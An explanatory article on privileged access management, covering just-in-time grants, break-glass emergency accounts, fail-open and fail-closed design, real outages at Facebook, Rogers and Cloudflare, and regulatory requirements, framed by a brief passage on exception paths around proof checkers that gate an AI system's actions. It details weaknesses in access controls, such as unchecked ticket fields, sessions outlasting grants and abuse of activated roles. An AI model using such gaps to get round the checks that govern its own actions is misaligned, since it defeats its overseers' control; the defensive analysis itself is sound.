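# Break-glass and just-in-time privileged access: how emergency exceptions to access controls work, how they fail, and what they imply for AI systems that must prove actions safe

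## What are privileged access, just-in-time access and break-glass access?

Privileged access is the right to read, change or disable things in a computer system that ordinary users cannot touch. Organisations that restrict these rights usually require approval before anyone uses them. Just-in-time access gives a person or program the rights on request, for a limited period. Many of these organisations also allow break-glass access, which gives the rights in an emergency without the normal approval, and rely on a log and a later review to catch misuse.

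Suppose a company's payment system stops at two in the morning because a database table is damaged. The administrator on call knows how to repair it, but company rules require a second person to approve any change to that database, and that person is not answering the phone. The administrator can wait while customers' payments fail, or use an emergency route that gives immediate access to the database, alerts the security team and records every command.

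The approval step in this case is a gate, meaning a check that an action must pass before it takes effect. Here a colleague does the check, but at other gates software applies a written rule or a program checks a mathematical proof. An exception path is any authorised way for an action to go ahead without passing the normal check. Getting round a gate with a stolen password doesn't count as an exception path, because nobody authorised it.

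The administrator's rights over the database are privileged access. *Security and Privacy Controls*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists creating system accounts, managing cryptographic keys and disabling or circumventing security controls among privileged functions. Such rights tend to allow much more than the task requires. For example, someone who can repair a table can often delete it too. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter on access control by Barrett, Joyner and other Google engineers, also includes the ability to reduce logging among the powers that come with access to infrastructure, which matters because emergency access depends on its log.

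The standard remedy for excess rights is the principle of least privilege. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial that security engineers still cite, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They mainly wanted to limit the damage from accidents and errors, which is smaller when the person who makes them has access to less. The principle also shortens investigations of misuse, because fewer programs have any given right.

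Least privilege also applies to how long access lasts, as Badman and Kosinski (2026) point out in *What is just-in-time access?*, an IBM introduction to the subject. Standing privilege is privileged access that a person or program holds all the time, even when not using it. In Badman and Kosinski's example, an administrator who needs a database only a few times a month can reconfigure it at any time. Anyone who steals the administrator's password can do the same. IBM, which sells tools to address this problem, reports that its incident responders found abuse of valid accounts in 32% of the cases they handled in one year. This is evidence that intruders often log in as real users, but it doesn't measure the harm from standing privilege because it includes ordinary accounts as well as privileged ones. Privileged access management (PAM) is the general name for the tools and procedures an organisation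 uses to decide who gets privileged access, for how long, and how it is recorded.

### How the two kinds of access differ

Just-in-time access replaces standing privilege with temporary rights that a user must request and that expire automatically. For example, an administrator with an ordinary account might request rights over a payment database for an hour and lose them when the hour is up. A person approves or denies each request, or the system applies a policy set in advance.

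Break-glass access drops or weakens that prior decision. Barrett and colleagues trace the name to fire alarm pulls with the instruction to "break glass in case of emergency". *Controlled BTG* (Tasali, Sublett and Vasserman, 2020), a paper on emergency override in medical systems, gives the fire extinguisher and the hospital "crash cart" as further examples of emergency equipment behind a physical barrier. The comparison fits well because anyone nearby can break the glass without approval, and everyone can see afterwards that it was broken.

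Computers reproduce the first two properties more easily than the last. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated the same idea with an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, which a thief can easily break into but not without leaving visible damage. They noted that computer designers seldom relied on recording break-ins instead of preventing them, because an intrusion usually causes no physical damage and a clever attacker can erase the traces. An emergency route therefore needs a record that its user cannot alter.

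The term "break-glass" was in use in medicine by 2004, when the Security & Privacy Committee's *Break-Glass* proposed emergency access to medical devices and information systems for operators whose normal login fails. Later writers use the term for permissions as well as logins, and they disagree about how many of the normal controls still apply. Barrett and colleagues describe a mechanism that bypasses the authorization system completely, while Badman and Kosinski describe one that grants elevated rights immediately but keeps a tight time limit, heavy logging and real-time alerts. NIST calls it "audited override" and leaves each organisation to define who may use it and when, such as when there is a threat to human life or to a critical mission.

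Just-in-time access normally requires a check before the action, while break-glass access relies on a record of the action instead. A time limit doesn't distinguish the two, since emergency access can have one too.

### Arrangements in between

Many real arrangements fall between a colleague's approval and break-glass access. With automatic approval, software checks the request against a prewritten policy and, if it complies, grants it within moments. Badman and Kosinski explain that programs need this because a service account, the identity under which a program runs, may request access thousands of times a day. The check still comes before the action, but no person reviews the request, so the protection is only as good as the policy writer's foresight.

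With self-approval, the requester states a reason and proceeds. The value of this step depends on whether anything checks the reason. Barrett and colleagues recommend that the requester cite a bug report, a support ticket or a customer case, which software can check. For example, a support worker who opens a customer's payment details must have a case that belongs to that customer. If the form accepts any text, the requester can enter a random ticket number, and self-approval is effectively break-glass access.

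Hospitals also use the label "break-the-glass" for an everyday deterrent to snooping that has little to do with emergencies. *Myth or fact?* (Henry, 2025), an American Medical Association article, describes functions that health systems can switch on to stop staff from snooping in the records of co-workers who are also patients. Some organisations require the step for every patient.

Approval by a colleague adds a second person's judgement, though sometimes only as a formality. Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may not feel able to refuse a manager or someone standing over the desk. A colleague who approves a whole session at a powerful command line also knows far less about what will follow than one who approves a single defined operation.

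Saltzer and Schroeder set out a scale of such checks half a century ago. In their example, a finance employee falls ill and the manager cannot give a co-worker access to the employee's budget file. Giving administrators authority over everyone's files solves the problem but leaves the administrators unchecked. Outside computing, that sort of authority comes with conditions. A savings bank manager, for example, may pay out on a lost passbook only after advertising the loss in a newspaper. The computer equivalent was a "prescript", a rule that takes effect whenever an administrator changes who may use a file. The mildest version with any effect logs the administrator's identity. Stricter ones delay the change by a day, hold it until a second person attempts the same change, or hold it until a designated authority sends a signal, as a court might. Logging alone corresponds to break-glass access.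 The one-day delay needs no approver and still gives other people time to object, but it is useless in an emergency that requires immediate access.

An access route's name does not reliably show which type it is. Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson (2025), in *The Data Enclave Advantage*, a white paper from the company AlienGiraffe AI, object that emergencies are used to justify keeping powerful accounts permanently active. They propose that several authorised people approve each use before short-lived rights switch on, and they still call this break-glass. By the definitions above, it is just-in-time access with a strict approval requirement. It removes the standing privilege, but an administrator who could not reach one approver now has to reach several. A better test than the name is whether a person or system other than the requester judged the request before the action took place.

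### Three reasons for an exception

People ask for exceptions in three different situations, and the right response depends on which one they are in.

**The gate is down.** The checking mechanism has stopped working, so no one has been able to judge the action. In the payment case, this would happen if the approval software ran on the same servers that failed. The medical operator whose login does not work is in the same position.

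**The gate is too slow.** It works and might well approve the request, but the answer will come after the harm. This is the administrator's problem, because the approver is asleep. It is also common in hospitals. ONC, the US federal office that coordinates health information technology, defines "emergency" broadly enough to include such delays. The term covers life-threatening events, and it can also cover normal patient care when timely access to a record becomes critical.

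**The gate blocks the action and the person believes the block is wrong.** Suppose the approver had been awake but had refused, citing a rule against changing payment tables at the end of the quarter. The rule's author had not considered damaged tables. Barrett and colleagues give more ordinary and probably more common causes, such as someone recently dropping off an authorised group or a policy changing in a subtle or incorrect way. The sick colleague's budget file is another example, because the access list worked exactly as its owner had set it.

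Overriding a disputed refusal differs from overriding a gate that is down or slow, because the gate has already made a judgement and the override sets one person's judgement against it. The people the gate is meant to stop will also say that it is mistaken. A backup checker helps when a gate is down, and more approvers or automatic approval help when it is slow. None of these fixes a wrong rule, which requires an appeal to someone who can change it.

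It can be hard for an engineer who is denied access to tell a disputed refusal from a failure of the authorization system. Barrett and colleagues describe a bad system update that causes incorrect denials on a large scale, and recommend break-glass access so that engineers can get in and repair the authorization system. In that case the system is still running and returning answers, but the answers are worthless. Each engineer sees what looks like a disputed refusal, and only the number of people locked out at once shows that the system has in effect gone down.

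### Failing closed and failing open

Designers also have to choose what a system does when a gate breaks and no person intervenes. It can fail closed, blocking actions until the gate works again, or fail open, letting them through. The Coder Cafe, an engineering newsletter, describes a service that fails closed. The service must validate every machine reboot, and it rejects the request if it loses a critical source of information.

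Security engineers generally prefer to fail closed. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that mistakes are easier to notice in a system that denies everything not explicitly permitted, because a design error tends to shut out a legitimate user, who complains. In a system that permits everything not explicitly forbidden, an error tends to let somebody in, and normal use may never expose it. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public list of software and hardware weaknesses, classes failing open as a flaw and typically attributes it to a wish to save on administration and support. Failing open also gives attackers a reason to cause failures. In one of the entry's examples, a network switch that normally sends traffic only where it needs to go can fall back to sending it everywhere, including to an eavesdropper, when its address table overflows, as it may during an attack.

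Hospitals tend instead to favor allowing access, because denying it can injure someone. According to *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a Norwegian doctoral thesis, care is often unpredictable and hard to fit to strict access rules, and in a crisis the availability of information takes precedence over privacy. A doctor who cannot see a patient's allergy may kill the patient, which is worse than the breach of privacy when a nurse wrongly sees a record. This argument is strongest for reading records. It is weaker when the same permissions also control equipment, because an override may then let someone change the dose of a life-sustaining drug, as Tasali and colleagues point out.

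Most safety-critical machinery denies when in doubt, because wrongly allowing an action usually does more harm than wrongly blocking it. A train wrongly held at a red signal is late, but one wrongly waved through may hit another train. This works only where stopping is safe, and an aircraft in flight cannot safely stop. Massacci argues in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle* that Saltzer and Schroeder's rule rests on a tacit assumption that a system's purpose is to use information. A user who is refused a file is no worse off than before, but a pilot who is refused control may be much worse off. Massacci's example is the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, in which the pilots tried to regain control from the aircraft's anti-stall software. Nine seconds later the software, acting on faulty sensor readings, put the aircraft into a dive.

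Failing open and break-glass access both let an action past a gate that has not approved it, but break-glass access requires someone to decide to use it and leaves a record. Some electromagnetic door locks fail open, releasing automatically when the fire alarm sounds. The University of Manchester's *Fire Safety* (2007) explained to staff that when a lock has "failed to danger", meaning that it has stayed locked, a small green break-glass box can release the door. Someone has to choose to break the glass, and the broken glass shows that the box was used. A computer system can likewise fail closed by default while keeping a deliberate, recorded way through.

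Under some proposals, an AI system could take a high-consequence action only after a checker had accepted a formal proof that the action met a stated specification. The checker can crash, take too long, or reject an action that the system's operators believe is safe, so the operators will want exceptions for the same reasons the database administrator does.

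## How does a just-in-time grant work?

A just-in-time grant begins with an organisation deciding who may request access. An eligible user then requests access, gets approval, holds the rights temporarily and then loses them. These steps are much the same everywhere, but systems differ in how much they check at each one.

Microsoft Entra Privileged Identity Management (PIM) controls administrator roles in Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon Web Services (AWS), a rival cloud platform, publishes TEAM, sample software that customers can install to grant temporary access to their accounts. AWS's *Temporary elevated access management with IAM Identity Center* is a step-by-step guide to TEAM. Google (2024) describes a third system, which it built for its own engineers.

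Google tries to make such grants rare. The book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* describes a Google project called Zero Touch Prod, which requires every change to production, the live systems that serve users, to come from automation, pass a software check first or go through an audited break-glass mechanism. Engineers mostly send commands to "safe proxies", programs that run a limited set of commands on their behalf, and request broader temporary access only when the proxies can't do the job.

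### Eligibility and the request

Suppose the administrator from the payment example needs to change a database table on an ordinary weekday. In PIM, the administrator is "eligible" for a role, meaning they can request its rights but don't already hold them. TEAM uses a written policy that names a user or group, the accounts they may request, the permissions they may use there, and whether a request needs approval. Google's engineers can likewise be eligible members of a production role, which is an identity that can run programs and read, write or delete the data it owns.

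At this stage, the system checks the request only against a list that someone wrote earlier. If a role on the list carries far more power than the task needs, a time limit does not reduce that power. AWS's *Security and resiliency considerations*, part of the TEAM manual, warns that the software does not ensure that the available roles are well designed.

An administrator requests a role in PIM by selecting it, typing a reason and choosing a start time and duration. The organisation sets the maximum duration for each role, from one to 24 hours. The administrator can also limit the request to particular resources. A TEAM request covers one account and one set of permissions. Both systems keep the request as evidence. A sample record from Microsoft includes the requester, the role, the reason, a ticket number, a duration of five hours and the time of the request, though much of this is only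 what the requester claimed.

The ticket number in particular is weak evidence. Microsoft calls the field information-only and does not match it against any ticketing system, and AWS says TEAM records the number for audits without trying to validate it. In June, Entra Diff (2026), a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, reported a preview feature that lets customers attach their own extensions to role activation. Customers could perhaps use these extensions to check tickets.

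According to Google's account of staff access to its cloud, its tools evaluate the person's stated reason, such as a support ticket or issue number, along with their role and the context. For sufficiently sensitive services, the reason must refer to an ongoing production emergency.

### Approval and authentication

PIM can activate a role as soon as it has checked eligibility, or it can wait for an approver. According to Microsoft, if the organisation requires approval, PIM emails the approvers and acts on the first response. A request expires if nobody responds within 24 hours. Both PIM and TEAM let a colleague approve a request, but not the person who made it. Both record the approver's decision and stated reason.

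Microsoft warns that an approval rule can lock an organisation out completely if all its top administrators are merely eligible and nobody has named an approver. It recommends naming approvers and keeping separate emergency accounts. TEAM blocks requests for any account that has no approver, which at least exposes the problem early.

Organisations also have to decide who should approve requests. Segment's *Access Service* explains that the company built a tool for peer approval because members of a central team know little about each request and may grant more access than the requester needs, whereas peers know the work better. Barrett and colleagues suggest that approvers who feel unable to refuse should have a way to refer doubtful cases to a security team afterwards, or that a percentage of approvals should be independently audited.

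Software can replace the approver if it has the relevant facts. *Zero Trust, Least Privilege, and Just-in-Time Access* (2025) attributes standing privilege to the difficulty of automatically updating people's access when their circumstances change, and argues that policy engines such as Cedar have made standing privilege easier to eliminate. For example, a rule could give the administrator database rights only during an on-call shift.

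Google's safe proxies show the approver the specific command to be run, whereas an approver in PIM or TEAM sees a role, a duration and a reason. In one of Google's example policies, a member of an administrators' group may run a tool that controls production jobs only after someone from a group of lead administrators approves the particular command. The engineer types the command, and the proxy checks the engineer's group, waits for approval, runs the command and returns the output.

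The system should also check that the requester is the administrator and not someone using a stolen session. PIM's basic setting may not require a new check, because it accepts multifactor authentication (such as a password plus a phone prompt) from earlier in the same session. Customers can set up a separate policy that requires a new sign-in for activation, but that sign-in also covers any other activation in the next ten minutes.

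Google requires a hardware security key and a trusted device. But Barrett and colleagues point out that requesters and approvers in a large company tend to use the same centrally managed workstations, so an intruder who can break into one may be able to break into another and approve the request from there. Their remedy, three-factor authorization, also sends the request to the requester's phone for confirmation. This helps against an intruder on the company's computers, but a dishonest administrator will confirm the request, so the company still needs a second person to approve it.

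### The session and its record

Once the request passes, PIM assigns the role within seconds. TEAM links the administrator to the approved account and permissions at the chosen start time. The administrator can then collect temporary credentials, which AWS says last one hour by default and can last up to 12. Google makes the engineer a member of the production role, typically for less than a day.

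The conditions for activating a role don't automatically apply to using it. Microsoft gives the example of a user who activates a role on a laptop that meets company security rules and then uses it from a computer that doesn't. Preventing this takes a second policy. Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026), a report by a security testing firm, criticises PIM for protecting only the moment of activation. An intruder who already controls one of the administrator's sessions may be able to wait for the administrator to activate the role and then use it too.

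The session log is the main evidence of what the administrator did. On AWS, the CloudTrail service records actions and who took them, and auditors can read the entries in TEAM during or after the session. By default, TEAM's log store keeps "management events", such as changing a database's settings, but not "data events", such as reading a stored file. An administrator who copied customer files might therefore leave no trace in TEAM unless the organisation had changed that setting.

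Google keeps a complete transcript when an engineer gets emergency command-line access to a machine. Barrett and colleagues warn that even a full transcript can be hard to audit, because reviewers have to replay the screens of some programs to understand them. Google also runs the commands through software that looks for malicious behaviour, but admits that such detection is "inherently reactive and vulnerable to evasion and obfuscation". The proxies leave a better record because each entry is one command with a known effect.

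### Expiry and revocation

When the time runs out, PIM removes the role within seconds and TEAM deletes the link between the administrator and the account. Access can outlast the grant in both systems. Some applications cache a user's role and continue to accept it after PIM removes it. In TEAM, the administrator can't open new sessions, but a session opened just before expiry runs until its own time limit.

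These delays add up when a company combines products. AWS gives an example in which PIM controls access to AWS and an administrator gets a one-hour grant. Applications can take up to an hour after the grant expires to register that it has ended. A session opened at the end of that hour lasts another hour, so the one-hour grant can give up to three hours of access. AWS corrected its own guide on this point in June 2025, so customers could easily get it wrong too.

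The log also has to cover any time a session continues after the grant ends. AWS's *Solution workflow* explains that TEAM records activity for an hour after the grant ends, on the assumption that sessions last the default one hour. If a customer allows 12-hour sessions, TEAM could stop recording long before the session ends.

Revocation ends a grant early, for example when the administrator has finished or someone suspects an intruder. Either the requester or an approver can revoke a TEAM grant at any time. PIM users can give up a role, though not in the first five minutes, and senior administrators can remove it. As with expiry, someone may still have to close open sessions separately.

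AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a quick way to revoke access through an ordinary AWS role. AWS attaches a rule that denies everything to anyone who took on the role before that moment or in roughly the next 30 seconds, including colleagues who may be repairing the damage. AWS also offers ways to block a single session. For the kind of session that TEAM creates, though, the procedure in AWS's *Revoke active IAM role sessions created by permission sets* assumes that the customer has already prepared a deny-all policy, so an organisation that first reads the instructions during a break-in will lose time preparing one.

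Even a perfectly timed expiry only prevents further actions. During a two-hour grant, an administrator with enough privileges can create a new account, copy a secret key, export a customer list or delete a table, and the expiry undoes none of this. The organisation has to find and close the new account, replace the key and restore the table from a backup, but it can't recall the customer list.

Some grants also let the holder weaken the system that issues them. Microsoft notes that people who manage sign-in policies can change or remove the conditions for activating roles. Someone who held that power for two hours could make every later grant easier to get. Compass Security also finds organisations that let administrators assign privileged roles with no end date, so someone granted such an administrator role for a short time could use it to create a permanent grant.

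### An illustration in privilege-hours

Time limits can greatly reduce how long administrators hold privileged access. Suppose a hypothetical company has 40 administrators with standing rights over a system. A week has 168 hours, so together they hold 40 × 168 = 6,720 privilege-hours a week. If each instead activates the rights three times a week for two hours at a time, the total falls to 40 × 3 × 2 = 240, a reduction of about 96%.

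The result holds up fairly well under less favourable assumptions. If each grant lasted two extra hours, as in the AWS case, the total would be 480 hours. Compass Security often sees maximum durations of more than four hours, which users tend not to shorten. Eight-hour grants would bring the total to 960 hours.

| Arrangement | Privilege-hours a week | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Standing rights | 6,720 | none |
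| Three two-hour grants each | 240 | 96% |
| The same, with two extra hours of access per grant | 480 | 93% |
| Three eight-hour grants each | 960 | 86% |

But cutting privilege-hours by 96% does not reduce risk by the same proportion. An attacker or a careless administrator can delete a database in seconds, well within a two-hour grant. Nobody was using the rights during most of the 6,480 hours removed. Administrators still do the same work, so they will probably mistype about as many commands. Time limits do prevent some accidents, such as when an administrator runs a destructive command after forgetting that their extra rights are still active.

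*Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), a conference talk by two Google engineers, calculates the risk of a major outage from the number of engineers with dangerous access, regardless of how long they have it. It assumes that each engineer has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that causes such an outage. The chance of at least one outage is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ for n engineers, which is just under 1.4% for a team of 14 and more than 75% for 1,400. The 0.1% is an assumption, but the calculation explains why Google wants a second person or a program to check dangerous commands. Shorter grants would reduce this risk only if they made each engineer less likely to make such a mistake.

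The effect on attackers depends on what activation requires. If PIM grants the role without approval, an intruder who controls an administrator's account and can meet the sign-in requirement can activate the role at any time, so the intruder's opportunity stays close to the original 6,720 hours. If a colleague must approve, the intruder has to fool the colleague or wait for the administrator's next activation, which in this illustration comes every 56 hours on average.

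Time limits work much better against someone who has stolen a password but can't pass the activation check, because the account has no special rights for most of the week. They also make misuse easier to notice than it is with standing rights, which need no activation, because a role activation at three in the morning can trigger an alert.

### When approval becomes a formality

The 40 administrators in the illustration make 120 requests a week, or more than 6,000 a year. Nearly all of these requests will be legitimate, and many will look alike. An approver who accepts every request without reading it will almost always be right, and will get fewer complaints than one who asks questions. The habit does no visible harm until an intruder makes a request.

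Compass Security advises against requiring approval for roles that staff use every day, because it adds little security and tires the approvers. Based on experience with customers rather than measurements, it suggests grants of 10 to 12 hours without approval for such roles, and two to four hours with approval for the most powerful ones. The design of the tools can also encourage approvers to approve requests without scrutiny. Microsoft says PIM lets approvers accept requests in bulk, and the sample approval in its documentation gives "Trusted User" as the justification. Although this is only sample code, it gives a reason to trust the person without showing whether the task needs the access.

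Google reduces the number of requests instead. Its proxies run harmless commands without approval, such as listing how much computing capacity a service uses. They require a second person's approval when a command could do damage. Google also audits temporary grants to find out which tool was missing, so that engineers won't need the same grant again. For its most critical services, grants are so rare that a security team reviews every one. This approach seems better, but it depends on engineers being able to build a safe tool for most tasks, and many organisations don't have the staff or the control over their software to do that.

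### Evidence on outages and breaches

Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages it evaluated. According to Czapiński and Wolafka, Google set criteria for which outages were in scope, analysed a sample of its written post-mortems and extrapolated to the rest. They also say the savings were significantly higher than the cost of adopting the system.

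The estimate is useful but is weak evidence about the effect of just-in-time access alone. It is a judgement about what might have happened, not a comparison of outages before and after the change. It also covers the whole project, including automation, software checks and limits on how fast a change can spread, and some of these probably prevent more accidents than a time limit does. It is also unclear which outages the percentage is based on, because the book refers to all the outages Google evaluated and the talk refers to outages "in scope".

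There appears to be no comparable figure for breaches. Most published arguments for just-in-time access come from companies that sell it, alone or as part of a larger product, and they mostly explain how it should help without measuring whether it does. Compass Security is more critical, but it says weak configurations are frequent without counting them.

Bistolfi and colleagues, who work for a vendor, use well-known breaches to argue for just-in-time access, but some of their examples fit badly. At Toyota and the security firm Darkbeam, misconfigured systems exposed data to the public. Outsiders could read it without administrator rights, so time limits on those rights would not have kept them out. The break-in they describe at Microsoft supports the argument better, because the attacker got in through an old test account that had kept elevated privileges. If those privileges had expired,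 the attacker would have had to request them again, and the outcome would have depended on whether anyone checked the request.

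## How does break-glass access work, and what do the rules require?

Just-in-time access depends on a working login system and often on an approver being available. Organisations use break-glass access when either is unavailable. They have to set it up in advance, because the emergency may leave them unable to create accounts or grant rights.

Microsoft publishes a break-glass procedure for customers of Entra, its login and access service. Most of the lockouts it lists have ordinary causes. If a company relies on a separate identity provider to check employees' logins, nobody can sign in when that provider goes down. A mobile network failure can stop administrators from receiving the codes they need to sign in. A company may also disable the account of a departing employee who was the last person with top-level rights.

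### Preparing the accounts

Microsoft advises customers to create at least two emergency accounts with the Global Administrator role. The accounts should exist only in Microsoft's cloud, so that staff can sign in when the customer's own servers or identity provider are down. They should also use a different sign-in method from the one administrators use every day. If administrators normally confirm their logins in a phone app, for example, the emergency accounts should use a physical security key, because a fault in the app would otherwise lock staff out of every account.

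Customers should also exempt these accounts from any rule that can block a sign-in, such as a requirement to use an approved device, because a mistake in such a rule may be what locked everyone out. Microsoft recommends keeping the role permanently active, since activating it might require an approver or a service that is unavailable. Emergency accounts are therefore a form of standing privilege. A company that moves all 40 of its administrators to just-in-time access still has at least two accounts that can do almost anything at any time.

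Routine security cleanup can disable an emergency account because nobody uses it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Identity and access management* (2026), part of the Australian government's security manual, tells organisations to disable privileged access after 45 days of inactivity. This makes sense for ordinary administrators, but it would disable an account that a company needs once in five years. Microsoft tells customers to exclude emergency credentials from automated cleanup and make sure they don't expire.

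NIST distinguishes emergency accounts from "accounts of last resort". An organisation creates an emergency account during a crisis, perhaps without the normal authorisation, and the account should switch off automatically after a set period. An account of last resort exists beforehand and has no automatic end date. Microsoft uses "emergency account" to mean what NIST calls an account of last resort. An administrator who was misled by the name and applied NIST's expiry rule to it would disable the company's only way to regain access.

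The company must then store the credentials where the right people can reach them. Microsoft recommends fireproof safes in separate, secure locations that several authorised administrators can access. It warns against tying the accounts to any employee's phone. A company can also split a credential, for instance by keeping a security key in one safe and its PIN in another, so that no one can use the account alone. This protects against a dishonest administrator, but it means that two people have to be reachable in an emergency, even at night. NIST tells organisations to consider this risk before they require two people to authorise an action that public safety may depend on.

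Alternatively, Microsoft allows each administrator to have a personal emergency account. The log then shows who acted, and an administrator can work from home without driving to a safe. But the company has more all-powerful accounts to protect.

### Using the account and closing it again

Suppose the login system fails overnight and the administrator from the payment example can't get into the database. Someone must first decide that this is an emergency. The Australian manual allows staff to use break-glass accounts only when normal authentication is impossible, and only for specific authorised activities. The administrator then takes the key from the safe, goes to a secure workstation reserved for this purpose, and signs in.

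Other people should learn quickly when someone signs in to an emergency account. Microsoft's sample alert searches the login records for these sign-ins and emails or texts other administrators if it finds any. The customer chooses how often the search runs, and an hourly search could give an intruder nearly an hour before anyone knew. The alert can also fail in a real emergency if it depends on the same network as everything else.

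The Australian Signals Directorate requires someone to record who is using the account, why, and what they do while the administrator works, because the log of a shared account may show only the account's name. If the administrator is alone, the record is their own version of events.

After signing out, the administrator could still use the credentials again, having handled them. Under the Australian manual, each break-glass account has a custodian, who should be the only person who knows its credentials. The custodian changes them after anyone else has had access and then tests the account. Without the test, a mistake in recording the new password might go unnoticed until the next emergency.

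Afterwards, the organisation reviews how the access was used. Microsoft tells customers to preserve the logs and decide whether the use was a planned drill, a real emergency or misuse. Reviewers then check whether each action fitted the authorised purpose. This is necessary even in a real emergency, because an administrator who signs in to repair a payment table could also copy the customer list.

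Microsoft recommends rehearsing the procedure at least every 90 days and whenever the IT staff changes. Authorised staff sign in, perform an administrative task and check that the alerts go off. They also update the list of people who may use the accounts, and change the combinations on the safes regularly and after anyone with access leaves. The company should tell its security monitoring staff about the drill beforehand so that they don't mistake it for a break-in. According to Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts*, a company that skips these tests may discover in a crisis that its credentials have expired or that its alerts don't work.

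The Australian manual requires an organisation to test its emergency access method only when it first sets it up, after fundamental infrastructure changes, and after changing an account's credentials. A quarterly drill seems safer, because people leave and security keys go missing even when the infrastructure stays the same.

### Why emergency access is hard to police

Break-glass access must work when everything else has failed, so it cannot depend on the controls that normally restrict access. An approver may be asleep, or a rule that checks the administrator's laptop may be faulty. Removing these controls makes emergency access more reliable but also easier to abuse. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that actions taken with break-glass accounts will "not be directly attributable to individuals, and event logs may not be generated". It still requires organisations to log the use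 of these accounts centrally, which may be impossible if the network is down.

Organisations can reduce the conflict by using controls that don't share a point of failure with the systems under repair. A safe and a guard with a sign-in book both work without a network. A phone on another carrier can receive alerts when the company's own network is down. These controls cost money and can delay repairs.

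The conflict is probably worst when the emergency is an attack. An intruder who breaks the normal login system gives staff a reason to use the company's most powerful credentials. If staff type them into a computer the intruder controls, the intruder gets them too. This is a good reason to keep a separate workstation for emergencies, even though staff then have to get to it before they can respond.

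### Outages in which staff could not get in

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's engineers lost their normal and backup routes into the company's data centres. The outage began at about 11:39 a.m. Eastern time and ended that evening, according to Communications of the ACM. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that a command during routine maintenance had disconnected the network linking its data centres, and that a bug had kept an automated tool from stopping the command. The servers that other computers use to find Facebook then withdrew from the internet, as Facebook had designed them to do when they lost contact with the data centres. Without these servers, many of the internal tools that engineers would have used to investigate stopped working.

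Facebook's out-of-band network, a separate route for reaching equipment when the main network is down, also failed. The company sent engineers to the data centres, but physical security makes the buildings hard to enter, and Facebook had chosen hardware that is difficult to modify even with physical access. Staff needed extra time to activate the procedures for entering the buildings and working on the machines.

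Facebook defended this trade-off, arguing that better security every day was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That may well be right, but the company didn't say in its account how many hours the security measures added to the recovery, so outsiders can't judge the trade-off. Facebook had never rehearsed losing the entire network between its data centres, but it had often rehearsed losing a data centre or a whole region, and it credits those drills with helping it restart safely.

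The Canadian telecom company Rogers repaired its equipment through a management network that ran over the same core network its customers used. According to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a report for Canada's telecom regulator, Rogers staff deleted a filter from the settings of some routers at 4:43 a.m. Eastern time on 8 July 2022. By 4:58 a flood of routing data had overwhelmed the core routers. More than 12 million customers lost service, and many could not reach emergency services on 9-1-1.

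Rogers engineers lost remote access to the management network, and neither the operations centre nor other critical sites had a backup connection from another company. Many staff couldn't phone one another because they used Rogers phones. Staff reached the operations centre two hours and seven minutes after the outage began. Rogers took close to five hours to send out SIM cards from rival carriers so that staff at remote sites could communicate.

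Staff took about 14 hours to identify the cause, partly because they could not at first read the failed routers' error logs. They had also made several changes that night and initially suspected the wrong ones. Rogers restored service gradually until 7:00 the next morning, so finding the fault took more than half of the outage. The report doesn't separate the time lost to poor access from the time lost to misdiagnosis, which would be difficult because engineers who can't see the logs are more likely to guess wrong.

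Rogers has since built a physically separate management network and bought backup connections from other providers. It told the CRTC in a July 2026 letter, listed in the regulator's *General Information* file on the outage, that it had carried out all of Xona's recommended measures.

**Cloudflare, November 2025.** Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for many websites, secures its internal tools with its own products. One of them, Cloudflare Access, checks the identity of people trying to use a company's internal applications. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) gives a timeline of a failure that affected Access. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database. The change unexpectedly doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare sends to all its machines, and the software that read the file crashed. Customers' traffic began to fail at 11:28. Access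 rejected most people's login attempts until 13:05, when engineers bypassed the faulty software. People who were already logged in kept their sessions.

The main fix came at 14:30, and all services were normal again by 17:06. A month later, in *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare acknowledged that its own security systems had kept staff from the tools they needed, both in this outage and in a shorter one on 5 December. Some internal systems also depended on others that had failed. Cloudflare does not say how long the lockouts delayed recovery. Its engineers first suspected an attack and became confident of the real cause only at 13:37, so the lockouts were probably one of several reasons for the delay.

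A similar dependency had caused login failures at Cloudflare five months earlier. During an outage on 12 June, single sign-on users could not log in to its customer dashboard because that login method relied completely on Access (Cloudflare, 2025).

Before these outages, only a handful of people could use Cloudflare's break-glass paths, which reached only some of the tools. By May 2026, Cloudflare had built backup authorization for 18 key services, and more than 200 staff had practised using it in a drill on 7 April. This should speed up repairs, but it also gives attackers more paths to try and more people to impersonate. Although Cloudflare describes in detail how it widened access, it says little about how it will police the wider use.

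### What the rules demand

Regulations and standards generally accept that organisations need emergency access. Most require or recommend a record of its use, but they leave many of the difficult choices to each organisation.

NIST's control AC-3(10) calls for "an audited override of automated access control mechanisms" and lets each organisation define the conditions for an override and the roles that may use it. A hospital could allow any doctor on duty to override access controls when there is a threat to life, and a bank could allow only two named managers to do so during a system failure. Both policies would satisfy the wording. The control sets no deadline for reviewing an override. The previous edition, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-3*, did not include the control in any of NIST's baselines, the standard sets of safeguards for systems of different importance, which suggests that organisations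 could treat it as optional.

The US HIPAA Security Rule, which protects electronic health information, requires a procedure for obtaining necessary patient information during an emergency. This requirement is mainly meant to keep the information available. It doesn't specify who may use the procedure or how soon someone must review its use, so a hospital has to decide both.

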